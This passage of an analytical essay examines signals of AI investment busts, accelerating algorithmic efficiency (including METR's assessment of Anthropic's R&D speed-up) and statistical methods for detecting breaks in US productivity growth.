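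Telecoms spending turned down much sooner after share prices did. New carriers had borrowed heavily since a 1996 law opened the market to competition, and equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent money to their own customers. When investors stopped lending, the carriers could cancel equipment orders quickly, and US telecoms investment roughly halved between 2000 and 2003. The Business Times notes that only a small percentage of America's optical fibre was in use in 2001. That was partly deliberate, because digging a trench costs more than the extra fibre a carrier puts in it.

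In both booms, the gap was already wide about two years before spending peaked, while usage gave no warning. Financing predicted the timing better, but its lead varied from less than a year to about two years, depending on how easily companies could cancel their commitments. The AI industry has both kinds of commitment. Meta has to honour most of its contracts, whereas a neocloud that can't borrow has to stop ordering. If a lasting withdrawal of credit began in October 2026, similar leads would mean that spending peaks between mid-2027 and late 2028, with growth slowing before then.

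Two cases can't establish a rule, especially as people remember these booms because they ended badly. An expansion in which revenue caught up would have had the same early gap but attracted less attention from historians. Counting only busts makes the gap look like a more reliable predictor of a downturn than it is.

After the railway and telecoms busts, traffic could grow for years on what bankrupt companies had built, because track and optical fibre last for decades. After an AI bust, data-centre buildings and power connections would last too, but the chips would need replacing within a few years. AI usage could therefore outgrow the leftover capacity much sooner, unless better algorithms reduced the computing that each task needs.

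## Signs of a turn in algorithmic efficiency and in the speed of AI research

An AI company that can't borrow money for more chips can still improve its algorithms. A forecaster who sees credit tightening therefore needs to know whether algorithmic efficiency is improving faster at the same time. That is hard to find out, because efficiency gains don't produce invoices or building sites that outsiders can count. Researchers instead calculate them as a residual, by attributing to better algorithms whatever capability growth isn't explained by growth in compute.

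### What is left after subtracting compute

The equation from Ho and colleagues, C = k ln F + b, shows how the subtraction works. If we write efficiency as A = exp(b/k), the equation becomes

C = k ln(F × A)

so capability depends on training compute multiplied by efficiency, a product that researchers call effective compute. Over a year,

change in ln A = (change in C)/k − change in ln F

If a laboratory's capability gain corresponds to 15× more effective compute and its training compute grew 5×, then its algorithmic efficiency grew 3×. If its training compute grew only 4×, efficiency grew 3.75×.

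Total factor productivity is the same kind of residual and has the same weakness. The residual includes any error in the measured terms and the effect of every cause of progress that nobody measured. For AI, these causes include better training data, more practice problems for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with automatic scoring), and models that reason for longer before they answer.

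The published estimates differ partly because they depend so heavily on k. Ho and colleagues' central estimate was about 6× a year. With the same yearly gain in capability, lowering k by a third gives 14×, and raising it by half gives about 3×.

MIRI's estimate of 16× to 60× is higher mainly because it tracks only the models that used the least training compute at each capability level. The first model to reach a level rarely uses compute efficiently, because its developer was trying to set a record. Later developers know that the level can be reached, and they can train a small model on a large model's answers without counting the large model's compute. MIRI's figure therefore describes how quickly later developers can reproduce an old result, which is probably faster than algorithms improve at the frontier. A forecaster who used one method last year and the other this year would find a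 large change in the rate of progress even if none had occurred.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The strongest evidence of a recent turn comes from one company, Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, examined whether the company's progress had sped up and how much of the change was due to AI.

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

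METR had unusually deep access. Its list of what it could see, quoted in thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes test scores for unreleased models, training compute in each area, headcount, spending on AI agents and Anthropic's own history of its algorithmic efficiency. METR could therefore see the inputs to the residual, while outsiders have to guess them.

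The main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

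METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, although more compute continued to contribute to Anthropic's progress. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the total speedup is 1.9×, AI adds about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR also thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

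Most of the help from AI came from assistants working under human researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". METR saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, data or compute would prevent further progress within twelve months, but its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

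Readers can check very little of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, including the estimates of algorithmic progress. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap. He also promised an analysis by Anthropic.

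There is some reason to trust METR's judgement anyway. According to thezvi, its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so the hidden evidence must have been strong enough to change their minds. But METR's staff disagreed about how to interpret it.

The confidence interval also covers only part of the uncertainty. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of method. If someone chose October 2025 as the break date after looking at the scores, the interval is too narrow, for the same reason that a break date found by searching the data needs a higher threshold.

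METR listed several reasons its figure could be wrong, and uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces them in German. The figure could be too high because the AECI consists of tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low because some growth rates had recently risen again and the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

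### Released models show much less

The case for a turn is much weaker based on public models alone. Epoch AI's index for the whole frontier shows no obvious bend in late 2025. Part of the difference from Anthropic's index may come from the tests used. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and multi-step tasks, while mathematics drives scores at the top of Epoch AI's index.

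But thezvi concedes that, from Anthropic's public models alone, one could argue that there was a single step up when Mythos Preview appeared in spring 2026 and no other change in the rate of progress. Mythos is a more capable model family than Opus, Anthropic's previous flagship. Three unreleased models weaken that argument. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October.

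Anthropic had been publishing its own estimates in system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models, and in a risk report.

| Estimate | Published in 2026 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk report, public version | August | Less than 2 |
| Anthropic's risk report, private version | Not published | Just below 2, possibly more |
| Opus 5.5 system card | September | At least 1.5 |
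| Haiku 5.5 system card | Before METR's study | 1.7 |
| METR, Anthropic's models including unreleased ones | November | 1.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | November | 1.4 |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the increase from 1.7 to 1.9 came from adding new unreleased models. The increase is small compared with METR's interval. The unreleased models matter more than the increase itself because they help show whether growth continued at the faster rate after Mythos.

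Anthropic's risk report shows how a threshold can affect what a company publishes. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, negligibly below the company's safety threshold of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

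A forecaster relying on the public wording would have recorded no signal in August and a signal in November, although the company's internal evidence had changed much less than that.

### How fast would algorithms have to improve?

If capability grows 1.9 times as fast while compute growth stays the same, the growth of efficiency has to rise by much more than 1.9-fold. Suppose that training compute grows 5× a year and efficiency 3×, so effective compute grows 15×. In natural logarithms, that is 1.61 + 1.10 = 2.71 a year. For capability to grow 1.9 times as fast, the logarithm of effective compute has to grow by 5.15 a year. Compute still contributes 1.61, so efficiency has to contribute 3.54, which means growing about 34× a year (exp(3.54) ≈ 34) instead of 3×.

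So efficiency would have to grow 34× a year instead of 3×. The increase is this large because compute keeps growing at its old rate, and the whole acceleration therefore has to come from efficiency. The calculation also magnifies the uncertainty in METR's estimate.

| Growth of capability relative to the old rate | Implied yearly growth of efficiency |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3× |
| 1.1 (lowest of METR's alternative analyses) | 3.9× |
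| 1.5 (bottom of the 95% interval) | 12× |
| 1.9 (METR's estimate) | 34× |
| 2.8 (top of the 95% interval) | 390× |

The fragile assumption is that k stays constant, so that a tenfold increase in effective compute always adds the same number of points. If k rose by 50%, the same acceleration would require efficiency to grow only 6× a year. If k rose 1.9-fold, efficiency could still be growing 3× a year, as before. k could rise because reinforcement learning turns extra compute into higher scores on easily checked tasks, or because new tests separate strong models more sharply.

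The 34× figure also depends on the starting values. If efficiency had been growing 6× a year before the acceleration instead of 3×, it would now have to grow almost 130×. For these reasons, 34× is better treated as a test of the assumptions than as a measurement.

Anthropic could test this by training a small model. If efficiency really grew 34× in a year, the small model could match last year's best model with about 3% of the training compute. It would have to be trained without the larger model's answers, because otherwise part of the saving would come from compute spent on the larger model. Anthropic could run this test cheaply and publish the ratio without revealing the method.

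### A jump can look like a new slope

A one-off gain in the middle of a short period also steepens a line fitted to that period. METR's trend for Anthropic since October 2025 is about 29 AECI points a year, which implies an old rate of about 15. Suppose the old rate never changed, but a new type of model added 7 points halfway through a year. A line fitted to evenly spaced scores from that year would rise 25.5 points a year, 1.7 times the old rate.

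Later scores can distinguish the two explanations, because only a change of slope would make them move steadily further from the old trend line. If AECI scores scatter about as much as recent ECI scores do, three quarterly observations after the jump should be enough to distinguish a slope of 15 points a year from one of 29. Epoch AI's method for reasoning models, which fits a separate line to each group, would also suit Anthropic's data.

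In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and found that the slope afterwards was still 1.63 times the old one. This rose to 1.69 when dprkay started the new slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to make use of it. These lines are based on very few models, but they suggest that a jump explains only part of the acceleration and that the slope also changed. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently.

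Reinforcement learning is a plausible source of a one-off gain. In a hypothetical laboratory, total training compute grows 5× a year, and capability depends equally on the logarithm of the compute used for pre-training, where a model learns from text, and the logarithm of the compute used for reinforcement learning. If the laboratory raises the share for reinforcement learning from 5% to 50% in one year, compute for reinforcement learning grows 50×, while compute for pre-training still grows 2.6×. Compute's contribution to capability grows about 1.5 times as fast that year as it would with fixed shares.

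The laboratory can't repeat this gain. If it raises reinforcement learning's share again the next year, from 50% to 75%, it progresses more slowly than it would with fixed shares, because pre-training loses more than reinforcement learning gains. A forecaster who extended the first year's trend would predict far too much progress.

METR's finding about training compute doesn't by itself exclude this explanation, because the total grows at the same rate throughout the example. METR could have checked, since it had figures for compute in each area, but the public can't. At least one cause other than AI is redacted in METR's report, where dprkay quotes an Anthropic researcher's comment: "My favored interpretation: [redacted non-AI factor]". dprkay also believes that reinforcement learning's share of training compute may already be too large to double again. If so, and if growth in that share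 was the redacted factor, some of the acceleration should fade during 2027.

### Earlier signals from inside the laboratories

Benchmark scores are slow to reflect better research tools, because a laboratory must first adopt a tool, use it to improve its methods, train a model with those methods and test the model. dprkay guesses that improvements in pre-training take three to six months longer to show up than later-stage improvements. Measurements of how researchers work could give an earlier warning.

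Spending on AI agents should be the first indicator to move. The most useful measure is the share of research compute that goes to agents rather than experiments. Laboratories are short of compute, so they have a reason to raise this share only if they think an agent's work is worth more than the experiments it displaces. METR saw Anthropic's spending on agents over time, but the public has only scattered figures from other laboratories. According to dprkay's reading of a company chart, the daily bill of an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile doubled to $7,500 between 10 July and 15 August 2026.

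That pace has to slow soon. Doubling every five weeks for another year would multiply the bill about a thousandfold, to $7.5 million a day for each such researcher. Even if the real cost to OpenAI is a tenth of the listed price, spending can double only a few more times. A slowdown in agent spending is therefore almost certain, so it would be a poor warning that research itself was slowing.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. thezvi quotes an extrapolation by the researcher Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and the work is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. The dates depend on the shape of the curve. A straight line from 1% to 26% reaches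 50% in February 2027, while an S-shaped curve through the same two points reaches it in October 2026. Anthropic also used its own models to produce the ratings, so a new model could change the measured share by rating the same work differently.

Tests on a fixed piece of training code avoid that problem. The evaluator gives every new model the same slow program and measures how much faster the model can make it run. Because the task never changes, scores from different years are comparable. But a large speed-up on one program may matter little for training as a whole. If the code that a model improves accounts for a fraction p of the running time, and it becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes

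1 / (1 − p + p/s)

times as fast. A 50-fold speed-up of half the process makes the whole less than twice as fast. Such tests also reach a ceiling once a model has found most of the available savings.

The same formula helps to interpret what Anthropic's staff told METR. Those who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure they had given a few months earlier for Mythos 5. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, and workers often overestimate their own speed-up. Even if the answers were accurate, the effect on the company could be much smaller. If AI made half of the research process 12 times as fast, the whole process would be 1.85 times as fast, compared with 1.7 times if that half were only 6 times as fast.

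From then on, faster coding adds almost nothing, and the total can't exceed 2× until AI speeds up the other half. So the range of research work that AI can do is a better signal than its speed at work it already does well. Model 2, one of the unreleased models, scored only 1.5 AECI points above Mythos 5. But on Anthropic's test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, it scored far above Mythos Preview's 54.8%, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. A forecaster who watched only the AECI would have missed most of this change.

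A shortage of compute for experiments can warn of a slowdown. Agents that write code faster produce more ideas to test, but each test still needs chips and time. If experiment compute grows more slowly than the number of proposed experiments, researchers have to wait longer for results. Efficiency growth could therefore slow at a laboratory whose customers use a growing share of its chips, even while its coding tools keep improving. The average wait for an experiment to start would be simple to track, but laboratories don't publish it.

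People inside the companies can read all these signals most easily. Tests of public models may also become less useful to outsiders. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### When a feedback loop sustains itself

Faster research produces better AI, and better AI can speed up research again. Whether this loop sustains itself depends on how much each round adds to the next. We can work out the condition from the equation for algorithmic progress that Whitfill and colleagues used, if we replace experiment compute with a broader research input R, which includes the work done by AI:

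dA/dt ∝ A<sup>1−β</sup>R<sup>λ</sup>

In the long run, each doubling of R produces λ/β doublings of efficiency, where β again reflects how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Now suppose that each doubling of efficiency raises the research input by θ doublings, because the same chips can run more AI researchers or more experiments. The loop then multiplies each round of progress by

r = θλ/β

If r is below 1, each round of improvement is smaller than the last. With r = 0.7, one doubling of efficiency leads to another 0.7 doublings, then 0.49, and so on, for a total of 3.3 doublings including the first. If r is above 1, each round is larger, and progress accelerates even if the company buys no more chips and hires nobody. At exactly 1, growth continues at a constant rate.

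A speed-up in research doesn't by itself show that r is above 1. Suppose λ = 1, β = 1 and steady growth in other inputs makes efficiency grow 3× a year. If AI suddenly doubles the research input and then stops improving, the growth rate of efficiency doubles at once. But the easiest new ideas run out sooner, so the growth rate falls to 1.2 times its old level after one year and 1.06 times after two. For the growth rate to stay doubled, AI's contribution has to keep growing.

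To detect a self-sustaining loop, researchers would need to measure the growth rate of efficiency over several periods and remove the effect of growth in purchased inputs, including chips, staff and training data. If efficiency kept accelerating while all these inputs stayed constant, r would be above 1. No laboratory has held its inputs constant, so researchers have to estimate the effect of each one.

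Existing estimates are far too imprecise for this. Suppose experiment compute has grown 3× a year and is the only input that matters. Then λ/β is the logarithm of efficiency growth divided by the logarithm of 3. Anson Ho's 80% interval for efficiency growth, 2× to 50× a year, puts λ/β between 0.6 and 3.6. That range includes values at which a loop with θ = 1 would fade and values at which it would explode.

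METR's study found faster progress without faster growth in training compute, which makes a strong feedback effect more likely. But training compute is only one input. dprkay guesses that the number of capability researchers grows 1.5× to 2× a year, and two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, one as the biggest factor. Spending on agents also rose. If money explains most of the acceleration, the feedback loop depends on revenue and investors, and a loss of credit could interrupt it.

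### Sixteen-minute tasks

Sceptics doubt that benchmark gains translate into faster research at all. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam compares benchmark-based forecasts with data on how employees of AI companies use their own models. At an 80% success rate, Google's models completed tasks that take people about 9 minutes. The figure for OpenAI's models was about 16 minutes, after an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Time horizons estimated from ECI scores were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

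Part of this gap comes from how METR measures tasks. It uses the time that a generally skilled programmer needs, and a specialist who knows the project may be as much as ten times as fast. A tenfold difference would reduce the gap for OpenAI from 33-fold to about 3-fold. Naam acknowledges this difference but puts more weight on the trend. OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark forecasts implied. If that continues, the benchmarks are a poor guide to both the level of research speed and how it changes.

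Researchers may give models harder work as the models improve, so the success rate on tasks of a given length could stay flat even though the models were getting better. Testing each new model on the same sample of real tasks would show whether this is happening.

Delegating short tasks to AI can also save a lot of time. Suppose a researcher gives an AI system a task that would take a person 16 minutes, spends two minutes checking the result and redoes the task in the 20% of cases where the AI fails. The researcher then spends an average of 2 + 0.2 × 16 = 5.2 minutes per task, about a third of the original time. METR's finding that most of the acceleration comes from AI assistance is therefore compatible with Naam's data. The saving shrinks quickly if checking takes longer, and it applies only to work that people can divide into small pieces. Choosing a research direction or waiting for a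 training run doesn't get faster this way, which limits the overall speed-up as in the formula for partial speed-ups.

Naam offers two other explanations for Anthropic's figures. First, spending and other inputs grew faster. He says an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attributes much of the acceleration to this growth. Second, Anthropic started behind its rivals and caught up. METR's lower estimate of 1.4×, based on all developers' models, fits the second explanation. However, METR suggests instead that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

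Catching up speeds up a company's growth only until it reaches the frontier. If Anthropic takes a clear lead and its scores keep rising at about 29 points a year, catch-up can't be the reason for the faster growth. If its growth falls back towards 15 points a year once it leads, much of the apparent turn was Anthropic catching up with other laboratories.

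## Breaks in productivity growth, and whether AI caused them

Faster research at Anthropic raises output per hour in the rest of the economy only if other companies use its models to produce more. US productivity growth has picked up, but it isn't yet clear whether this is a break in the trend. Output per hour grew at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 but by only 2.1% over the year, according to preliminary figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported by The Tribune (2026). The BLS had not revised these figures by 4 December.

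Output per hour in the nonfarm business sector, which is about three-quarters of the economy, has grown 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle (2007 to 2019). But the average since 1947 is 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), so growth may have returned to normal after a weak period.

### Capital, skills and total factor productivity

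Economists split growth in output per hour into three parts:

growth of output per hour = s × growth of capital per hour + (1 − s) × growth of workforce skills + growth of total factor productivity (TFP)

Here s is capital's share of income. Workers now receive 53% of the value of output, so s is about 0.47. If companies increase the equipment available for each hour of work by 2%, output per hour rises about 0.9%, even if nobody finds a better way to use the equipment. TFP growth is the rest of the growth in output per hour.

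A data-centre boom can raise capital's contribution to growth before AI makes anyone else more productive. Suppose an economy produces 10,000 a year, and companies build data centres that earn 100 a year and need almost no staff. Growth accounting measures new capital's contribution by what it earns, so the data centres contribute 1%. Their effect on output per hour depends on their customers.

| Who buys the computing, and what they do with it | Output per hour | Capital's contribution | TFP |
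|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers or foreign companies buy it | +1% | +1% | 0 |
| Domestic companies buy it and produce 150 more | +1.5% | +1% | +0.5% |
| Domestic companies buy it and produce no more than before | 0 | +1% | −1% |

When consumers buy computing from data centres, output per hour rises even though workers elsewhere have become no more productive. When domestic companies buy it and gain nothing, their extra costs cancel out what the data centres earn, and TFP falls. Building the data centres also adds to output before they open, but importing chips for them doesn't, because statisticians subtract imports.

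Capital and skills can account for most of the growth in output per hour over long periods. Output per hour grew about 1.5% a year both in 1974–1995 and since 2004. The San Francisco Fed (2020) puts average growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part not explained by capital and skills, at 0.6% a year in the first period and 0.4% in the second.

Capital also seems to account for much of the recent growth in output per hour. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) compares output per hour with a measure of TFP that adjusts for how intensively companies use their workers and machines. The two moved together for most of the period just after the pandemic, but output per hour then grew faster than TFP while companies invested heavily in AI. A similar gap opened around mid-1996, before the full benefits of computers and the internet appeared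 in the data, so weak TFP growth doesn't rule out a later boom.

### How late economists recognised earlier breaks

US productivity growth has had three lasting changes since the Second World War, in about 1973, 1995 and 2004. The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025) gives average growth of 2.9% a year from 1947 to 1972, 1.5% from 1973 to 1996, 2.9% over the next ten years and 1.6% from then until 2022. In its model, the last two changes come in 1997 and 2005, so the exact dates are uncertain even in hindsight.

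Recognizing a break in productivity growth late can do harm. In the 1970s, policymakers were slow to notice that productivity growth had slowed, and they overestimated how fast the economy could grow without causing inflation. Many economists believe this contributed to the decade's high inflation.

In the 1990s the Fed's policymakers held off raising interest rates because they believed new technology was raising productivity. Fed chair Alan Greenspan argued that productivity must be growing faster than the official figures indicated, because profits were rising while prices were stable. He was right, but a statistical model wouldn't have provided much evidence for his view. When the San Francisco Fed ran its current model on data only up to 1997, the estimated probability of a high-growth period was rising but far from conclusive. Even this test used revised data, which are clearer than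 the figures Greenspan had.

### How regime-switching models work

The San Francisco and Cleveland Feds both use regime-switching models, in which productivity growth moves between a high state and a low state that each last for years. They use these models to estimate the probability that the economy is in each state. In the Cleveland Fed's model, which James Kahn and Robert Rich developed, output per hour grows 3.0% a year in the high state and 1.3% in the low state.

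A simplified version of the model takes two steps each quarter. It first allows for a small chance that the economy has changed state since the last quarter. If each state lasts ten years on average, this chance is 2.5%. It then uses the latest annualised growth figure, x, to update the odds that the economy is in the high state:

new odds = old odds × exp[(3.0 − 1.3)(2x − 3.0 − 1.3) / (2σ²)]

where σ is the typical size of the quarterly noise. Growth above 2.15%, halfway between the two states, raises the odds, and growth below it lowers them.

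In the BLS data for the whole business sector, quarterly growth from the start of 2024 to mid-2026 had a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. With that much variation, a forecaster who starts with a 50% probability that the economy is in the high-growth state should raise it to 65% after seeing only the 3.6% growth in the third quarter of 2026, but lower it to 48% after seeing the whole year's 2.1%. The latest year's growth therefore provides almost no information about which state the economy is in.

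Kahn and Rich (2003), in *Tracking the New Economy*, found that productivity data alone weren't enough to identify a change of state. They added consumption and workers' pay to the model, which can help because both should follow productivity in the long run but have different short-term noise.

Kahn and Rich claimed that their method would have detected the 1990s change within one quarter. A later test by the Cleveland Fed was stricter because it used the data available in August of each year. The estimated probability rose distinctly in 1998, and by 1999 it nearly matched the estimate made with hindsight. For the 2005 slowdown, the estimate shifted distinctly in 2006 and nearly matched the hindsight estimate by 2007. The slowdown is the fairer test because Kahn and Rich built the model after seeing the 1990s boom but before the slowdown.

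A forecaster can expect this model to take one to two years to detect a break in productivity growth. It also gives false alarms, mainly around major economic turning points such as the 2007–2009 recession.

### Current estimates of the trend

| Model | Data it uses | Latest data | Probability of the high-growth state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland Fed | Output per hour, pay and consumption | Third quarter of 2024 | 41% |
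| San Francisco Fed | Output per hour | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 57% |
| San Francisco Fed | TFP | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 21% |

The 41% figure is two years old and is due in large part to a government revision of past data. The two San Francisco estimates differ because output per hour includes the effect of new capital and total factor productivity (TFP) doesn't.

Output per hour grew at annualised rates of 0.8%, 2.1% and 3.6% in the first three quarters of 2026, averaging about 2.2%, again close to the midpoint between the Cleveland Fed's two states. If the San Francisco model has similar states, these quarters would have barely changed its 57% estimate. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026), a San Francisco Fed commentary from September, credits productivity with keeping the economy growing at a solid pace. But it puts trend GDP growth at 2%, almost the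 same as the 2.1% growth over the previous four quarters.

Pay data don't support a high-growth state either. Real hourly pay rose only 1.0% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, less than half as fast as output per hour. Kahn and Rich's model assumes that pay eventually keeps up with productivity, so weak pay growth should lower the probability of a high-growth state. If AI lets companies produce more while paying a smaller share of their income to workers, this assumption fails, and the model could miss a productivity boom.

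Having only two states also limits the model. If growth settled permanently at 2.2%, between the two states' growth rates, the estimated probability of the high state might never get close to 0 or 1. If AI raised growth to 6%, that probability would be close to 1, but the high state would still represent growth of 3.0%.

Learning models avoid this problem by letting the trend take any value. After each new observation, the forecaster moves the estimate part of the way towards it:

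new estimate = old estimate + g × (latest growth − old estimate)

The gain, g, is small when most of the variation in growth is noise. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Rochelle Edge, Thomas Laubach and John Williams, 2007) examines how economists estimated long-run productivity growth in the 1970s and 1990s. The published estimates changed slowly after each break, and a simple rule of this kind described them well.

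For example, suppose a forecaster believed in late 2019 that trend growth was 1.5%, and then saw steady growth of 2.2% for 27 quarters. With a gain of 0.025 a quarter, the estimate would now be 1.85%, only halfway to 2.2% after almost seven years. With a larger gain, the estimate would adjust faster, but the pandemic's extreme swings would also have moved it much more.

### Did AI cause the pickup?

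The timing of the productivity gains does not fit well with AI as the main cause. The faster growth since 2019 began three years before ChatGPT was released, and some of the gains in 2023 probably came from supply chains recovering after the pandemic. Business-sector productivity growth then slowed from 3.0% in 2024 to 2.2% in 2025 and 2.1% in the year to mid-2026. AI models improved greatly over that period and more companies adopted them, so growth should have risen if AI were the main cause.

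Economists already disagreed about AI's role when output per hour grew at a rate first estimated at 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025. Capital Economics' *Productivity boom* argued that the surge was structural and that AI was bringing benefits well beyond the investment in data centres. It estimated that GDP had grown by as much as 4.0% in the fourth quarter, which implied that productivity was still surging. The BLS later estimated that nonfarm output grew 1.3% that quarter and output per hour grew 1.6%. Those figures remove much of the evidence for a lasting surge, though they don't show that AI had no effect.

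Michael Gapen, an economist at Morgan Stanley, emphasised cyclical causes instead, according to Fortune (2026). When demand recovers, companies can often produce more for a while with the staff and machines they already have. This raises output per hour, but should raise the San Francisco Fed's TFP measure much less, because that measure adjusts for how hard companies work their staff and machines. The measure's weak growth is therefore consistent with a cyclical recovery, but also with growth from new capital.

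Weak hiring can also raise productivity without AI. If hours grow one percentage point more slowly and the capital stock grows as before, capital per hour grows one point faster. With a capital share of s = 0.47, that adds almost half a point to growth in output per hour. Companies that stop hiring beginners also end up with a more experienced workforce, which raises the contribution of skills to productivity growth.

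If AI were replacing many workers, unemployment should be rising and vacancies falling. But The Standard's *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4.0%* (2026) reports that unemployment fell from 4.5% to 4.0% in the year to November 2026 and that vacancies in October were near their highest level in two and a half years, even though the economy lost 6,000 jobs in November. The workforce is shrinking because more people are retiring and the government has restricted immigration. Economists estimate that the US now needs at most 40,000 new jobs a month to keep up with its working-age population, compared with more than 150,000 in 2024.

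AI may still explain part of the weakness in the job market. Uncertainty about AI makes some companies reluctant to fill vacancies, and young people are finding it very hard to get work. But Oxford Economics concluded around the start of 2026 that companies weren't replacing workers with AI on a significant scale and were mostly correcting earlier overhiring.

Comparing industries is a more direct test. If AI is responsible, productivity should have accelerated most in industries that use it heavily. Manufacturing is a rough comparison group, because language models probably help less with factory work than with office work.

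| | 2007–2019 | End of 2019 to mid-2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonfarm business | 1.5% | 2.1% | +0.6 points |
| Manufacturing | 0.1% | 0.5% | +0.4 points |

Productivity growth rose by two-thirds as much in manufacturing as in nonfarm business as a whole. If the same general causes affected both, AI and anything else that favours services would explain only about 0.2 percentage points of the increase. This estimate is crude because the BLS measures manufacturing output differently, manufacturing is itself part of nonfarm business, and its growth may have changed for unrelated reasons, such as tariffs. A better test would rank many industries by their use of AI in 2023 and compare how much each one's productivity growth has changed since then.

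AI could explain the whole pickup of 0.7 points a year, but only if adoption is fast and the savings are real. For small changes, the gain in productivity is roughly the share of business costs that AI affects multiplied by the saving on those costs. If AI cuts those costs by 25%, companies would have to apply it to another 2.8% of all business costs every year, or 8.4% over three years. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add only about 0.1 points a year, as the Cleveland Fed notes. His estimate predates AI agents that can work on their own for hours, so it's probably too low for current systems.

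Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't gives weak evidence of AI's effect on productivity, because early adopters may already have been more productive. A better study would compare offices of the same company that received an AI tool at different times, ideally in random order.

### The productivity J-curve

AI could be making companies more productive even if the official figures don't show it yet. Companies that adopt a new technology have to retrain staff, redesign jobs and reorganise their data. Statisticians count the hours and wages that go into this work but mostly don't count the results as investment. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that measured productivity growth is therefore too low at first and too high later, when the investment raises output.

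Suppose a company's 100 workers produce 100 units a year, and the company takes five of them off production for two years to reorganise the work around AI. Output falls to 95 units a year, so measured output per worker falls 5%. In the third year the five return to production, the new methods make all 100 workers 4% more productive, and output rises to 104. Measured productivity grows 9.5% that year, but more than half of the growth comes from the five workers returning to production.

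After adjusting for unmeasured investment related to computers and software, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated that US TFP was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than the official figures indicated.

Unmeasured investment affects measured productivity growth only when it changes as a share of output. If companies spend a constant 3% of output on reorganisation, this lowers the level of measured productivity but does not slow its growth. To hide one percentage point of growth a year for three years, such spending would have to rise by 3% of output over that period. In the US nonfarm business sector that is about $700 billion a year, compared with the almost $1 trillion that Gartner expects AI providers to spend on infrastructure worldwide in 2026. Some hidden investment is likely, but $700 billion a year would be a very large amount to go unnoticed.

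The J-curve theory is hard to disprove, because disappointing figures can always be explained as an early stage of the curve. The computer revolution began in the 1970s, and productivity growth stayed low for more than twenty years. A forecaster who relies on the theory should therefore set a deadline. For example, they could predict that by the end of 2027, companies that reorganised around AI in 2024 will be growing more productive than similar companies. If they aren't, the investment is more likely to have failed.

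### More code, but few more releases

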